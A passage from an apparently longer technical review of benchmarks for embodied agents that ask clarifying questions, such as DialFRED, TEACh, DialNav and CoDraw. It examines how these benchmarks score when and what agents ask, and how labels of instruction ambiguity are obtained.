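| When its learned policy predicts a need | 34.5% | 45.4% | 4.4 |

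(The HANNA figures come from a repeatable evaluation that Nguyen and Daumé added later and recommend over their original one.)

These benchmarks clearly reward asking and good timing. The learned HANNA policy succeeded more often than the agent that asked every five steps, with about 40% fewer requests. Some of that lead may come from training, since the researchers had to weaken one part of the comparison agents' training objective to keep their training from collapsing. In familiar houses, the two succeeded about equally often (86.7% against 86.6%), although the learned policy still asked less. In new houses, many of the remaining failures happened after the agent had asked for help. When a perfect navigator followed the assistants' directions for the agent, success rose from 45% to 79%.

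But the agents learned to recognise when they were lost, rather than when a command was unclear. In both tasks any matching object counts, such as a pillow in any bedroom, so the agent never has to find out which one the requester had in mind. It also couldn't find out by asking, because the requester leaves after giving the command and the helpers only know routes.

VNLA trained agents with some of the teacher's rules removed, and the results show that learning when to ask from this teacher is very different from learning to recognise an unclear command. The three rules about confusion, standing still and leftover budget were enough on their own, giving 35.5% success in new houses. The other two, which depend on knowing where the goal is, gave 5.6%, slightly worse than never asking. The three useful rules concern the agent's hesitation over its next move or its remaining budget, so an agent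 that had settled on the wrong pillow and walked straight towards it would trigger none of them until its steps had nearly run out.

### Two agents in conversation

Roman and colleagues turned CVDN back into a live search, with programs in both roles. One network walks, a second writes questions, and a third, the guide, sees images of the next five hops and writes answers. Before it speaks, their RMM ("recursive mental model") agent runs copies of itself to simulate where the conversation would lead. The stronger version samples three candidates at each point. During training, it follows the branch that ends closest to the goal. At test time it can't measure that distance, so it follows the path that the walking network gives the highest probability.

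The reward for all three networks is goal progress, so a question should earn reward when its answer moves the agent closer to the goal, which was not possible in the original task. The agent still doesn't choose when to ask. It asks after every four steps, because the human followers asked after 4.5 steps on average, and it can have up to 20 exchanges.

In new houses, RMM gained 5.6 m when it used the whole conversation and 7.3 m when it had only the name of the object. The researchers' simpler networks also did better without the conversation, as did every agent in familiar houses, where RMM gained 14.0 m with dialogue and 18.9 m without. Roman and colleagues suspect that the agents without dialogue had learned how to search rather than how to use language. The task rewarded good questions, but the questions and answers were too poor to help. In one conversation, a comparison network asked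 "should i go into the room?" and its guide wrongly replied "you are in the goal room". Human pairs always reached the goal, usually with three or four questions, while RMM's progress levelled off after 10 to 15 questions, with less than a quarter of the distance covered.

RMM's scores are not comparable with the 2.35 m of the first CVDN agent, although both are called goal progress. RMM's scores cover a whole search, in which a perfect walker would gain about 29 m in new houses, while the earlier score covers the stretch after one exchange. A score of 8 m would be close to human level on the original task, but only about a quarter of the perfect walker's gain in a full search.

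Shrivastava and colleagues addressed the missing decision about when to ask. They froze their trained navigator and added a small classifier on top that predicts at each step whether to ask or walk. The labels come from the CVDN recordings, with steps where the human asked as positive examples and all other steps as negative ones. In new houses, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 61%. Balanced accuracy averages the recall on steps where the human asked and the recall on steps where the human walked, so a classifier that never asks gets 50%.

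This classifier learns to imitate when people ask questions, as does the model that Shi and colleagues trained on Minecraft conversations. That is a doubtful target because many of the human messages were like "Ok, now where?" and patience varies a lot from person to person. Better timing also could not change the navigator's score in metres, because the navigator was frozen. Shrivastava and colleagues proposed letting the classifier trigger the questions in RMM's live game, so that its timing could affect the navigation score.

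### A guide who cannot see the follower

In CVDN, VNLA and RMM, the helper knows exactly where the agent is. A vague "help" therefore gets the same directions as a careful question, so an agent gains nothing by asking well. *DialNav* (Han, Min and colleagues, 2025) removes this knowledge. Its guide knows the house and the goal but has to work out the follower's position from what the follower describes.

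This changed how people talked. Han and colleagues recorded 2,231 searches by human pairs, mostly with the same kind of hint as CVDN. The follower described the scene in 97% of first messages in a hand-checked sample. Questions averaged 28 words, and conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges because the guide gave long directions once the follower's position was clear. Some later messages were true clarifying questions. One follower asked whether "sharp left turn" meant going between the stove and the big wooden table. This question was about what the guide meant, but only in the directions, which fitted two paths. About 13% of later exchanges included a clarifying question, and 14% included a check that the follower had reached the right room.

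The benchmark scores the complete loop. The agent decides whether to ask and writes the question, the guide program estimates the position and answers, and the agent walks on. A run succeeds if the agent stops in the goal room. Han and colleagues compared this with an agent that gets only the hint, and with a guide that is told the true position:

| Houses | No dialogue | Dialogue | Dialogue, position known |
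|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 18.2% | 27.0% | 31.4% |
| New (validation) | 15.4% | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| New (test) | 12.7% | 11.9% | 17.3% |

Asking raised success by almost nine points in familiar houses but didn't help in new ones. Success in new houses fell by about four searches out of 276 and two out of 285, which is too little to show that dialogue does harm. The guide's estimate of the position was wrong by about 22 m on average, in houses where the whole route averages 31 m, so its directions often started from the wrong part of the house. When the guide was given the true position, success was again higher with dialogue than without it.

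The agents with and without dialogue also failed in different ways. In the new validation houses, the agent without dialogue passed through the goal room in 33% of runs but stopped there in only 15%, because it had no information about which room was the right one. The agent with dialogue walked less and passed through the goal room in 21% of runs.

DialNav comes closer than the earlier benchmarks to rewarding a good question, but the results from its current agents hardly show this. Han and colleagues tested three question-writing models in familiar houses: their standard one, the same one without its preliminary training, and LLaVA-1.5, a general model for images and text. The success rates were 27.0%, 27.7% and 27.3%, respectively. LLaVA's questions were much more fluent, rated 9.0 out of 10 against 4.7, but they didn't help the guide locate the follower any better. The number of questions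 mattered more. With the two methods that let the agent decide when to ask, success rose with the number of exchanges and levelled off after three or four.

### One laptop among several

A newer group of benchmarks makes the goal itself unclear. The instructor says "Find a laptop" or "Search for the chair", but the house contains several and only one is the target. Researchers call this instance goal navigation, because the agent has to reach a particular instance of the category. The agent has to find out which object the instructor means and how to get there, and it can ask about either.

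The two kinds of question overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose four rooms each contain a laptop, and the agent reaches them through a fork whose two branches each fork again. An agent that asks "Which way?" at both forks and hears "left" and then "right" reaches the correct laptop without learning what distinguishes it from the others. If someone then moved the laptop to another room, the agent would have to ask for directions again. An agent that had asked "Which laptop?" and heard "the silver one with stickers" could recognise it in any room, but both agents would have a perfect success rate.

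CoIN, a benchmark for collaborative instance navigation, avoids this problem by restricting the questions. According to *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark allows questions about the object's attributes and its region of the house, but forbids questions about the route. If asking raises success under these rules, the agent must have used information about the target. Region questions are a borderline case, because an answer like "It is in the study" tells the agent both which laptop is meant, if the others are elsewhere, and where to go.

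In VL-LN Bench, from late 2025, an oracle that knows the whole house answers questions about both where to explore and which object is the right one. *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on this benchmark that sorts its questions into three types. The agent asks information questions, such as "What does the washing machine look like?", at the start or whenever it knows too little about the target. It asks route questions at branching points in the house, and disambiguation questions when it is near a candidate object and unsure about it.

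SAIN keeps the answers in memory and uses them for the rest of the search. When it sees a possible target, a vision-language model describes the object. A language model then compares the description with the facts from earlier answers and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The agent rejects the object if the score is below a lower threshold and walks up to it if the score is above an upper threshold. If the score is in between, the agent waits until it is close enough to the object and then asks. It also adds the answers to route questions to a map of corridors and gives higher priority to unexplored areas that fit the directions.

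The agent succeeded in 25.4% of searches, compared with 20.2% for the best earlier agent that used dialogue. A search counts as successful only if the agent stops within 25 cm of a viewpoint from which the intended object is visible. Cao and colleagues also report success weighted by path length (SPL), which multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path the agent took:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in W} \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_j}{p_j}\right)$$

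$N$ is the number of searches and $W$ is the set of successful ones. For search $j$, $\ell_j$ is the length of the shortest path and $p_j$ is the length of the agent's path. SPL rose only from 13.07 to 14.17. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful searches, which fell from 65% to 56%. SAIN found more of the right objects but took longer detours to reach them, perhaps because the additional successes were the harder searches.

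Neither figure shows how much of the gain came from knowing what the instructor meant. In Cao and colleagues' example episode, the agent asks one question about the washing machine and two about the route. The first answer describes the machine as white-gray and front-loading but also places it in the storage room, so the answer to an information question can also give directions. The disambiguation questions can leave the target unclear, because the oracle answers "yes" exactly when the target is in the current view and within three metres. If two chairs stand side by side in front of the agent, "yes" doesn't tell it which one to approach.

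Zhao and colleagues object to success rates of this kind because an agent can raise its score by repeatedly asking for directions. Their benchmark uses a weighted success rate, which penalizes each question according to its type. Some episodes also place similar objects in the same room as the target, which separates the two abilities without any penalty. Directions to the room don't help an agent choose between two laptops on one desk. The agent has to learn something about the target laptop or have someone confirm the one it is looking at.

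## How do household task benchmarks score questions?

Household chores give an agent more to ask about than a search for a room does. An order to make a salad leaves open how many slices of tomato to include, and a wrong guess can be permanent because slicing can't be undone. For *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) recorded pairs of crowd workers doing such chores in AI2-THOR, a simulator of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. The instructor (TEACh's commander) sees the task, the remaining steps and a map, and can look up any object's location, but can't touch anything. The follower can walk, pick things up, open, slice and pour, but doesn't know the task. Either can message the other at any time.

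The dataset contains 3,047 successful sessions. An average session has about eight messages from the instructor, five from the follower, and 132 physical actions. The twelve kinds of task range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. Many have parameters, such as which objects to put where or how many slices to serve, which brings the total to 438 variants. The follower can only learn which variant applies from the instructor.

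### Three tasks, and one chance to ask

Padmakumar and colleagues made three benchmark tasks out of these sessions. Execution from Dialog History (EDH) splits each session at the messages, into between three and four pieces on average. For each piece, the agent receives the conversation up to that point, the human follower's earlier actions, and the images that went with them. It must then produce the same changes the human made in the rest of the piece. In one session, the human is boiling a potato and finds that the pot doesn't fit into the sink. The agent that takes over at the next piece succeeds if the pot ends up on the stove, full of water, with the potato boiling in it.

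In Trajectory from Dialog (TfD), the agent receives the whole conversation at the start and has to do the whole task. It doesn't see when in the session each message was sent. If the human follower asked halfway through how many tomato slices to serve, the agent has the answer before it begins.

In Two-Agent Task Completion (TATC), programs play both the instructor and the follower, and there is no recorded conversation. The instructor program looks up what is still missing and must tell the follower in words, and the follower program can write back. TATC is the only one of the three tasks in which an agent can ask questions.

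Scores depend on the final state of the simulated home. Success is 1 if that state meets every required condition and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success is the share of required conditions met. Making coffee has two conditions, a clean mug and coffee in it, so an agent that fills a dirty mug gets 0 for success and 0.5 for goal-condition success. An attempt ends when the agent stops, after 1,000 steps, or after 30 failed actions.

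Both scores also have a version weighted by path length. It works like SPL in navigation, but compares the agent's number of physical actions with the human's instead of with the shortest path. An agent that makes coffee in 110 actions when the human needed 55 gets 0.5. Messages don't count as actions, so asking questions wouldn't lower the score.

Published goal-condition scores are sometimes lower than the success rate, even though a successful episode meets all its conditions. This is probably because the scoring program pools the conditions of all episodes instead of averaging the episodes' scores. Suppose an agent meets the single condition of one episode and misses all nine of another. Its success rate is 50%, but its pooled goal-condition score is 10%. Tasks with more conditions therefore count for more in the goal-condition score than in the success rate.

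### TEACh scores without questions

The first agents did poorly. Padmakumar and colleagues adapted the Episodic Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the words, images and past actions together. Its basic version succeeded in about 5% of EDH test pieces and well under 1% of TfD tasks. A version given the images but none of the words succeeded in 5.9% of EDH pieces in familiar rooms and 4.2% in new ones. The conversation, including every answer the human followers had obtained, therefore made hardly any difference.

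For the two-agent task, the researchers spent about 150 hours writing rules by hand for a pair of programs, which completed 24.4% of the sessions. The programs made coffee 55% of the time but never boiled a potato or prepared a sandwich, because the researchers didn't get the rules for those tasks to work. The instructor program sends the names of the actions to perform, with screen coordinates for the objects to click. These messages can't be unclear, so the follower has no reason to ask, and the 24.4% measures planning and execution. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) reports that success was close to zero with a trained follower and an instructor program that sends only the text of the next step.

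Most later work has used the two tasks in which the agent does not ask questions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022) chose EDH for *DANLI* because their agent would not have to write dialogue. The agent keeps a map of the objects it has seen and plans with explicit rules. It succeeded in 16.7% of pieces in new rooms, compared with 7.4% for the Episodic Transformer in their own tests.

*Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates on TfD of 36.5% in familiar rooms and 31.2% in new ones. Its agent gets object identities and positions directly from the simulator, and GPT-4o writes a plan from the conversation. When a step fails, GPT-4o checks whether the step matters, whether something else has to happen first, and whether there is another way to do it. Without this recovery process, the success rate in new rooms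 was 22.1%.

The agent never consults the instructor, but it gets similar help at one stage. If it has finished its plan and the simulator's success test shows that the task is still incomplete, it gets another chance to work out what is missing. A human follower would have to ask "Is that everything?" to learn that the task was incomplete, but no score records the agent's use of the test as a question.

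TEACh is still in use in 2026. For example, *Functional Cache Grafting* (Chun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test how quickly and reliably a language model can write control programs, which is again unrelated to asking questions.

### ELBA and the answers it gives itself

Shen, Bis and colleagues (2023), in *ELBA*, added questions to EDH. Their agent starts from the Episodic Transformer and checks before each action how confused it is. One version measures confusion by entropy, as VNLA's teacher did:

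$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The agent considers asking a question if the entropy over its next action, or over the choice of object when the action involves one, is above 0.9. With natural logarithms, three equally likely options give an entropy of 1.10, but two give only 0.69, so an agent split evenly between two objects would go ahead without asking. Two knives on the table might not raise the entropy at all, because the underlying network predicts only the kind of object ("knife") and not which one.

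The other version measures how much the network's internal state would change if the network were trained as though its own prediction were correct. A large change (a large gradient) indicates an uncertain prediction.

A confused agent then generates several questions with their answers, picks a pair that seems relevant, and adds it to its input. If this reduces its confusion, the agent keeps the pair, which counts as a question asked. Otherwise, the agent discards it. The agent therefore sees the answer before deciding whether to ask, which it could not do with a human instructor.

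Some answers contain facts from the simulator, such as where an object is or what it is made of. The rest come from the agent itself. A language model trained on TEACh sessions reads the conversation and predicts the remaining steps, such as "place the potato on the desk". The program takes "desk" as an answer, and another language model writes a question for it. No instructor is involved, so if nobody has mentioned how many slices to serve, an answer about the number is a guess.

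Shen and colleagues compared the agent with the same network without questions:

| | Never asks | Asks, by entropy | Asks, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar rooms | 15.1% | 15.8% | 15.4% |
| Goal conditions, familiar rooms | 15.7% | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Success, new rooms | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Goal conditions, new rooms | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

In new rooms, the entropy version's success rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, reported as a relative gain of 16%. In familiar rooms, its goal-condition success rose more clearly, by 3.5 points, but its success weighted by path length fell from 2.3 to 1.6.

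It's doubtful that even these gains come from new information. In familiar rooms, the entropy version succeeded in 15.6% of pieces when it could use only questions and answers written by its own language models, and in 16.0% when it could use only the templates, most of which draw on the simulator. In new rooms, neither kind alone raised success above the silent agent's 4.9%. The self-written answers come from a conversation the agent already had, so their value of information in the strict sense is zero. They may still help in the way that writing down a plan does.

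Another test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers blanked out the questions but kept the answers, success fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, lower than for the agent that never asks. Yet an answer like "The mug is on the table" is just as informative without the question "Where is the mug?" The network seems to react to the form of the added text about as much as to its content.

The agent with templates also asked an average of 44 questions per task, and a version that asked every three steps did slightly better with 102. Human followers sent about five messages in a whole session, and an EDH task covers only part of a session. Few people would put up with 44 questions, but the score doesn't count questions. In a small user study with six example episodes, participants found 81% of the questions relevant to the task and 61% relevant at the moment the agent asked. One agent kept asking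 about the cabinet where a salt shaker would go before it had found the shaker.

Shen and colleagues also let questions be asked by HELPER, an agent in which GPT-4 writes the plan as a short program. HELPER asked about errors it encountered, and its success rate rose from 9.5% to 11.1%. These questions are help requests, because an error in carrying out a step is weak evidence of whether the agent has understood the task.

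### DialFRED puts a price on each question

Unlike ELBA, *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) was designed to teach the agent when a question is worthwhile. It builds on ALFRED, an earlier benchmark of household instructions without dialogue. DialFRED cuts and recombines ALFRED's tasks into 25 types of short task, such as going to the microwave and opening it, and often shortens the instruction to the main action ("Open the microwave").

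Crowd workers supplied 53,000 questions and answers. Each worker watched a ten-second clip of the room, read the instruction, and chose a question that might help. The menu offered three types:

- location ("Where is the knife?")
- appearance ("What does the knife look like?")
- direction ("Which direction should I turn to?")

Workers could also type their own question. They then watched an expert do the task and answered the question themselves, so the data contain no replies from a separate instructor with a goal in mind. Two workers judged each task, and their choices of question agreed only slightly more than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). As with the Minecraft and CVDN recordings, the questions people asked are an unreliable target for imitation.

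During the tests, an automatic oracle answers questions using the simulator's data, with replies such as "The fork is behind you on the countertop." It can answer only the three question types on the menu.

The agent has two parts. A performer, again an Episodic Transformer, carries out the actions. A questioner looks at the instruction and the current image and outputs either a question type and an object, or nothing. It first learns to imitate the crowd workers and then improves by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

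| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Task completed | +1.0 |
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Each question | −0.05 |
| Each question the oracle can't answer | −0.1 |

An agent that completes a task in 20 steps after one question earns $1.0 - 0.20 - 0.05 = 0.75$. The penalty for a question equals the penalty for five steps, so asking increases the expected reward if it saves more than five steps or raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. These penalties apply only in training. The benchmark's main score is the success rate, with the number of questions reported beside it.

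In new rooms, the results were:

| When the agent asks | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.3% | 0 |
| A random type of question, or none, at the start | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| A random question when confused | 29.5% | 0.52 |
| Every valid question at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| Learned policy, at the start only | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Learned policy, at any time | 33.6% | 0.71 |

(Success in familiar rooms was higher, up to 47.8%, but the questioner had done its reinforcement learning on those same tasks.)

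The learned policy that could ask at any time did slightly better than asking every question, while asking less than a quarter as many. The 1.6-point difference is about 22 of the 1,363 tasks, so the reduction in questions is the more reliable result. Asking random questions achieved almost two thirds of the learned policy's gain over never asking.

But comparing the other rows with "never" exaggerates what asking contributes, because the agent in that row had a different performer. It was trained on instructions alone, while all the others used one trained on instructions with questions and answers. The policy that asks only at the start asked about 0.37 questions per task, so its performer received no answer in most tasks, yet success still rose by 14.4 points. If the answers alone were responsible, roughly two in five of them would have had to turn a failure into a success. That could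 be true, but the performer may also have become better through training on questions and answers. Running the second performer without questions would have settled this, but Gao and colleagues don't report such a run.

When the researchers cut the penalty per question from 0.05 to 0.002 and let the agent ask after every step instead of every five, it asked 21.4 questions per task and its success rate rose to 34.7%. Under the original penalty, that many questions would have led to a total deduction of 1.07, more than the reward for completing the task. An agent's apparent need for help therefore depends heavily on the penalty researchers choose.

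### The same agent with and without questions

*HELPER-X* (Sarch, Somani and colleagues, 2024) allows a cleaner comparison. It extends HELPER so that one agent can work on four benchmarks, including TEACh and DialFRED. The agent retrieves examples of instructions and matching programs from a memory and gives them to GPT-4, which writes a new program. For DialFRED, *HELPER-X* adds functions that ask the oracle the three types of question. The agent asks when it doesn't know where a needed object is, or when it has seen several objects of the same kind and doesn't know which one the task requires.

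In new rooms, this agent succeeded in 16.5% of DialFRED tasks without questions and 19.0% with them, a difference of about 34 tasks. The gain of 2.5 points is much smaller than the 15 points in Gao and colleagues' table. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, since an agent that carries out instructions poorly can fail even with good answers, as the IGLU builders would have. Still, the smaller gain is the better estimate of what questions add, because the rest of the agent stayed the same.

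Success on DialFRED can also rise for other reasons. In *DialMAT* (2023), an agent trained with a different method reached 39% success on 678 of the tasks in new rooms, compared with 31% for the original baseline. (The official test set isn't public.) The paper's example of a success is the instruction to move to the floor lamp and turn it on, which doesn't need clarifying unless the room has more than one floor lamp.

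### Where it is, what it looks like, and what was wanted

As in the search for one laptop among several, a higher success rate with questions shows better understanding of the instructor only if the answers told the agent what was wanted. For an instruction to pick up the knife, DialFRED's three questions do different work in different rooms:

| Question | One knife in the room | Two knives, one intended |
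|---|---|---|
| Where is the knife? | Helps to find it | Also tells which one, if they are in different places |
| What does the knife look like? | Helps to recognise it | Also tells which one, if they look different |
| Which direction should I turn to? | Helps to reach it | May lead to the right one without telling which it is |

All three questions are requests for help when the room has only one knife, but when it has two, a question about location or appearance can clarify which knife the instructor meant. A good answer can then change the outcome, because DialFRED requires one specific object. The published success rates combine both kinds of room. They could be separated by splitting the tasks by the number of matching objects and comparing how much asking helps in each group. If asking helped only when several objects matched, that would be good evidence that the agent was finding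 out what the instructor meant.

Most of the questions from Gao and colleagues' questioner seem to have been about getting to the object, since 65% concerned location, 21% direction and 14% appearance. The researchers then retrained it with an oracle that withheld half of the answers about location. The share of location questions fell to 47% and direction questions rose to 38%, while success dropped only from 33.6% to 32.2%. The agent could largely replace location questions with direction questions, which makes sense if it mainly needed a way to the object. Withholding half of the answers about appearance lowered success by 1.2 points. Differences this small could be chance, so they don't show which type of answer matters most.

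TEACh's tasks leave room for questions about what the instructor wants, such as how many slices to serve, but in its EDH and TfD benchmarks the human follower has already asked them. TEACh also often accepts any matching object, as VNLA does with pillows, so asking "Which mug?" can't raise the score in those cases, even if the instructor wanted the blue one.

There is separate evidence that agents can often succeed on familiar instructions without understanding them well. *RoboFollow* (2026) scores whether a robot's control model identified what the instruction meant, separately from whether it carried out the movement. In a scene that tested spatial relations, the model π0 scored 98.2% on this measure under conditions like those in its training and 0% after a minimal change, so its earlier success evidently had not depended on understanding the spatial words. None of the models compared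 needed to ask anything, but the same doubt applies to an agent that succeeds after receiving an answer to its question.

Newer household benchmarks come closer to testing whether agents ask about the goal itself. In *ZeroHero* (2026), which also penalizes agents for asking questions, a request may omit where an object should go, what to do with it or how many are needed. *SMH-Bench* (2026), which tests smart-home assistants, uses a language model to judge each question. The model passes a question only if it targets something missing from the user's intent, such as which device, which action or what time, and rejects "What do you want to do?" as too broad. By that standard, DialFRED's "Which direction should I turn to?" would always fail, and "What does the knife look like?" would pass only when there was more than one knife.

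## How do we know an instruction needed a question?

Passing a smart-home agent's question only if it targets something missing from the request, as SMH-Bench does, assumes that somebody already knows what is missing. The labels behind every score for over-asking or under-asking rest on the same assumption. Researchers mostly get these labels from people's judgements, or by taking a clear command and deleting part of it. (They can also define need by how much an answer would be expected to improve the outcome.)

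### Annotators who disagree

In IGLU, one crowd worker decided whether each instruction was clear, and the three who re-judged 100 of the instructions reached only "fair" agreement. Mohanty and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would arise if the annotators gave out the same labels at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

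An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. "Fair" usually stands for values between about 0.2 and 0.4.

Suppose two annotators each mark 13 of 100 instructions as unclear, which is IGLU's overall rate, and their alpha is 0.3. The disagreement expected by chance is $2 \times 0.13 \times 0.87 = 0.226$, so they disagree on $0.7 \times 0.226$, or about 16 of the 100 instructions. Both mark the same 5 or so instructions as unclear, and each marks about 8 more that the other considers clear.

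If we scored the second annotator against the first, as we would score a program, the F1 for unclear instructions would be about 0.39 and the macro F1 about 0.65 (0.70 if alpha were 0.4). The best IGLU teams reached 0.76. A program can beat a second person because it learns which instructions workers usually mark, while the second person has their own habits. A high score therefore shows that the program predicts the workers' judgments well, but those judgments may still be doubtful.

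Some of the disagreement probably comes from different standards. One person is happy to put a block "near the tower", and another wants to know the exact cell.

### Questions that players chose to ask

Researchers can look at what followers did in a real exchange instead of asking people to judge whether an instruction needed a question. CoDraw is a drawing game for two players. The instructor sees a clip art scene and describes it in typed messages. The follower rebuilds the scene by choosing pictures from a gallery and setting their position, size and direction. The follower can ask questions, but nobody tells them to. The dataset contains 9,993 games.

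Madureira and Schlangen marked the clarifying questions in these games. Two annotators decided whether each of 13,727 different follower messages asked for more information in order to carry out an earlier instruction. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement). They found 8,807 such questions, about 11% of all follower messages, and 59% of the games contained none.

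The kappa of 0.92 means that people can easily recognise a clarifying question, but the annotators didn't judge whether the instruction before it needed one.

Madureira and Schlangen's models were much better at recognising clarifying questions than at predicting them. When a model saw the follower's message and had to classify whether it was a clarifying question, its average precision was 0.988. When it saw only the conversation up to that point and had to predict whether the follower would ask one, its average precision was 0.347. Average precision summarises a classifier's precision across all possible thresholds, and random guessing would score 0.113 here.

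The model may have reached even 0.347 with little understanding of the instructions. On the validation games, hiding the follower's own earlier messages from the model lowered its average precision by 0.087, hiding the latest instruction lowered it by 0.050, and hiding the instructor's earlier messages lowered it by only 0.001. The model seems to have learned largely that a player who has asked before will ask again. The data don't identify the players, so nobody can tell whether a question came from a cautious player or an unclear instruction. Madureira and Schlangen say they can't tell whether players in the games without questions had no need to ask or didn't want to make the effort.

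The rules of the game also made wrong guesses easy to fix. The follower could move or resize any picture later, and the instructor could look at the follower's drawing once and correct it. The same follower might ask much more often before an action that can't be undone, such as slicing a tomato.

In *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?*, Madureira and Schlangen (2023) had one annotator record the form and subject of each question for a second version of the labels. About 80% of the questions concerned the instruction just before them, so a dataset that attaches every question to the latest instruction links about a fifth of them to the wrong one. Yes-or-no questions such as "owl is med?" were the most common form. A player who asks this probably already has a guess and wants to confirm it, and a less careful player with the same guess would just draw a medium owl.

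Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, measured how often CoDraw players asked when something was missing. They used keywords to group the opening instructions of the games by what the instructor had left out:

| Opening instruction | Instructions | Followed by any clarifying question | Followed by a question about the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a picture but no size | 2,274 | 23% | about 6% |
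| Names a picture but no location | 240 | 49% | about 24% |
| Names one picture with size and location | 3,805 | 8% | – |

Players asked more when a detail was missing. But of the players who had to choose a size without being told one, only about one in sixteen asked about it. Testoni and Fernández suggest that some players take more risks than others, and some hope that the instructor will mention the detail later.

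Whether one person asked a question is therefore a very noisy label for whether the instruction needed one. If a program asked about the size after all 2,274 instructions in the first row, and we counted a question as needed only where the human player asked one, the program's precision would be 0.23, even though the size was missing every time. A program that never asks would agree with the human player in 77% of cases.

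Every CoDraw game uses a different scene, so each instruction has only one follower. That follower's decision to ask or not is weak evidence of whether the instruction needed a question, because another follower might have decided differently. With ten followers per instruction, researchers could at least record what share of them asked.

### A program needs different answers from a person

Testoni and Fernández then tested whether a drawing program was uncertain at the same moments as the human players. They measured its uncertainty about which picture to draw and about the picture's size, direction and position. A classifier that used these four measures to predict the human questions had an average precision of 0.188, compared with 0.142 for a random baseline. The program's uncertainty fell as it got better at drawing, so the measures tracked its ability, but they were weak predictors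 of when people asked.

In a second experiment, the program could ask what size a picture should be and got the true answer. The researchers varied how it decided when to ask:

| When the program asks about size | Sizes drawn correctly |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% |
| Where the human player asked about size | 77.3% |
| Where a model trained on human questions predicts one | 80.1% |
| When its own uncertainty about size is high | 82.4–87.3% |

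The range in the last row reflects different thresholds for how uncertain the program had to be before it asked a question. At the threshold that produced the most questions, it asked about 3.5 per game, while the model trained on human questions asked at most 1.5, so the rows alone aren't a fair comparison. But using the program's own uncertainty also worked better when the number of questions was the same. The model trained on human questions did about as well as asking at random moments.

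Whether a follower needs to ask depends partly on the follower. A person may be able to work out a tree's size from the rest of the description when a simple network can't, and the network may have no information about the details that worried the person. That is a good reason not to train a program to ask where people did, but it doesn't make the program's uncertainty a true label of whether an instruction needed a question. A weak program can be uncertain about a clear instruction, as Mehta and colleagues' builder probably was, and a question it asks for that reason is still over-asking from the instructor's point of view.

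### Deleting a detail on purpose

ALFWorld-Clarification labels orders without human judgement. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* builds it from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with orders such as "put a clean mug on the desk". In half of the tasks, the paper removes either the object or its destination, chosen at random, which leaves orders like "put a mug somewhere". It labels these orders "underspecified" and counts the unchanged ones as clear. The labels are consistent and take little work to produce.

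Deleting a word from an instruction doesn't always delete the information. If "mug" is deleted from an order to put a mug in the coffee machine, the follower can infer it from common sense. If the destination is deleted but the room has only one table, the follower may be able to infer the destination from the scene. A follower that goes ahead in these cases has done nothing wrong, but it is counted as under-asking. "Somewhere" could also mean that any place will do.

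The deletion can also make the missing detail too easy to notice, because it leaves "something" or "somewhere" in its place. People who forget a detail don't leave a placeholder. The instructor who wanted four blocks, for example, didn't write "of some colour". A companion benchmark for online shopping removes words like "black" and "leather" without replacing them. Across five language models, the average F1 for asking was 0.68 in the household version and 0.46 in the shopping version. The placeholders may explain part of this gap, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

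In the shopping version, the rates reported for GPT-5.1 correspond to questions about 4 of 38 shortened requests and 11 of 43 untouched ones. The model asked more often about the requests that were supposed to be clear, which casts particular doubt on the labels. The deleted words didn't prompt most of its questions. Perhaps it asked because no product in the shop quite met a long list of requirements. The benchmark's creator recommends that future tests use ambiguity that arises naturally.

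*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) shows how to check whether the context gives away the answer. Its agents do data science rather than housework, but the method applies to both. In one task, the agent has to predict bicycle rentals from a table with a column called "count". The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" containing the same values in a different order, and changed the request to "predict value".

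Human reviewers and language models then checked each altered task against four requirements:

- at least two readings of the request are reasonable
- they remain reasonable after a look at the data
- the choice between them changes how a competent person would do the task
- the alteration removed nothing else

Of 149 candidate tasks, 112 passed screening. Some of the others failed because a clue elsewhere, such as a submission format that made the scoring rule obvious, still revealed the answer.

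For the 51 tasks with a decoy column, Stoisser and colleagues also tried six ways of guessing the right column, from simple statistics to asking leading language models. The guesses were right between 49% and 63% of the time, and no method was reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. With only 51 tasks, these results can't rule out a moderate leak of the answer (the 95% confidence interval for the best method reaches 75%), but they are much better evidence that a question was needed than the deletion alone.

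A household benchmark could do the same by showing people the shortened order and the room and asking them to fill in what's missing. If nearly everyone names the right object, the order didn't need a question. Orders that people guess right nine times in ten are harder to judge. Whether that is often enough to skip the question depends on how bad a mistake would be, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record.

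### The share of unclear commands

Even with perfect labels, a high accuracy score can be misleading if most commands are clear. On IGLU's test set, a model that never asks classifies 1,129 of the 1,293 instructions correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 87.3% but a macro F1 of only about 0.47.

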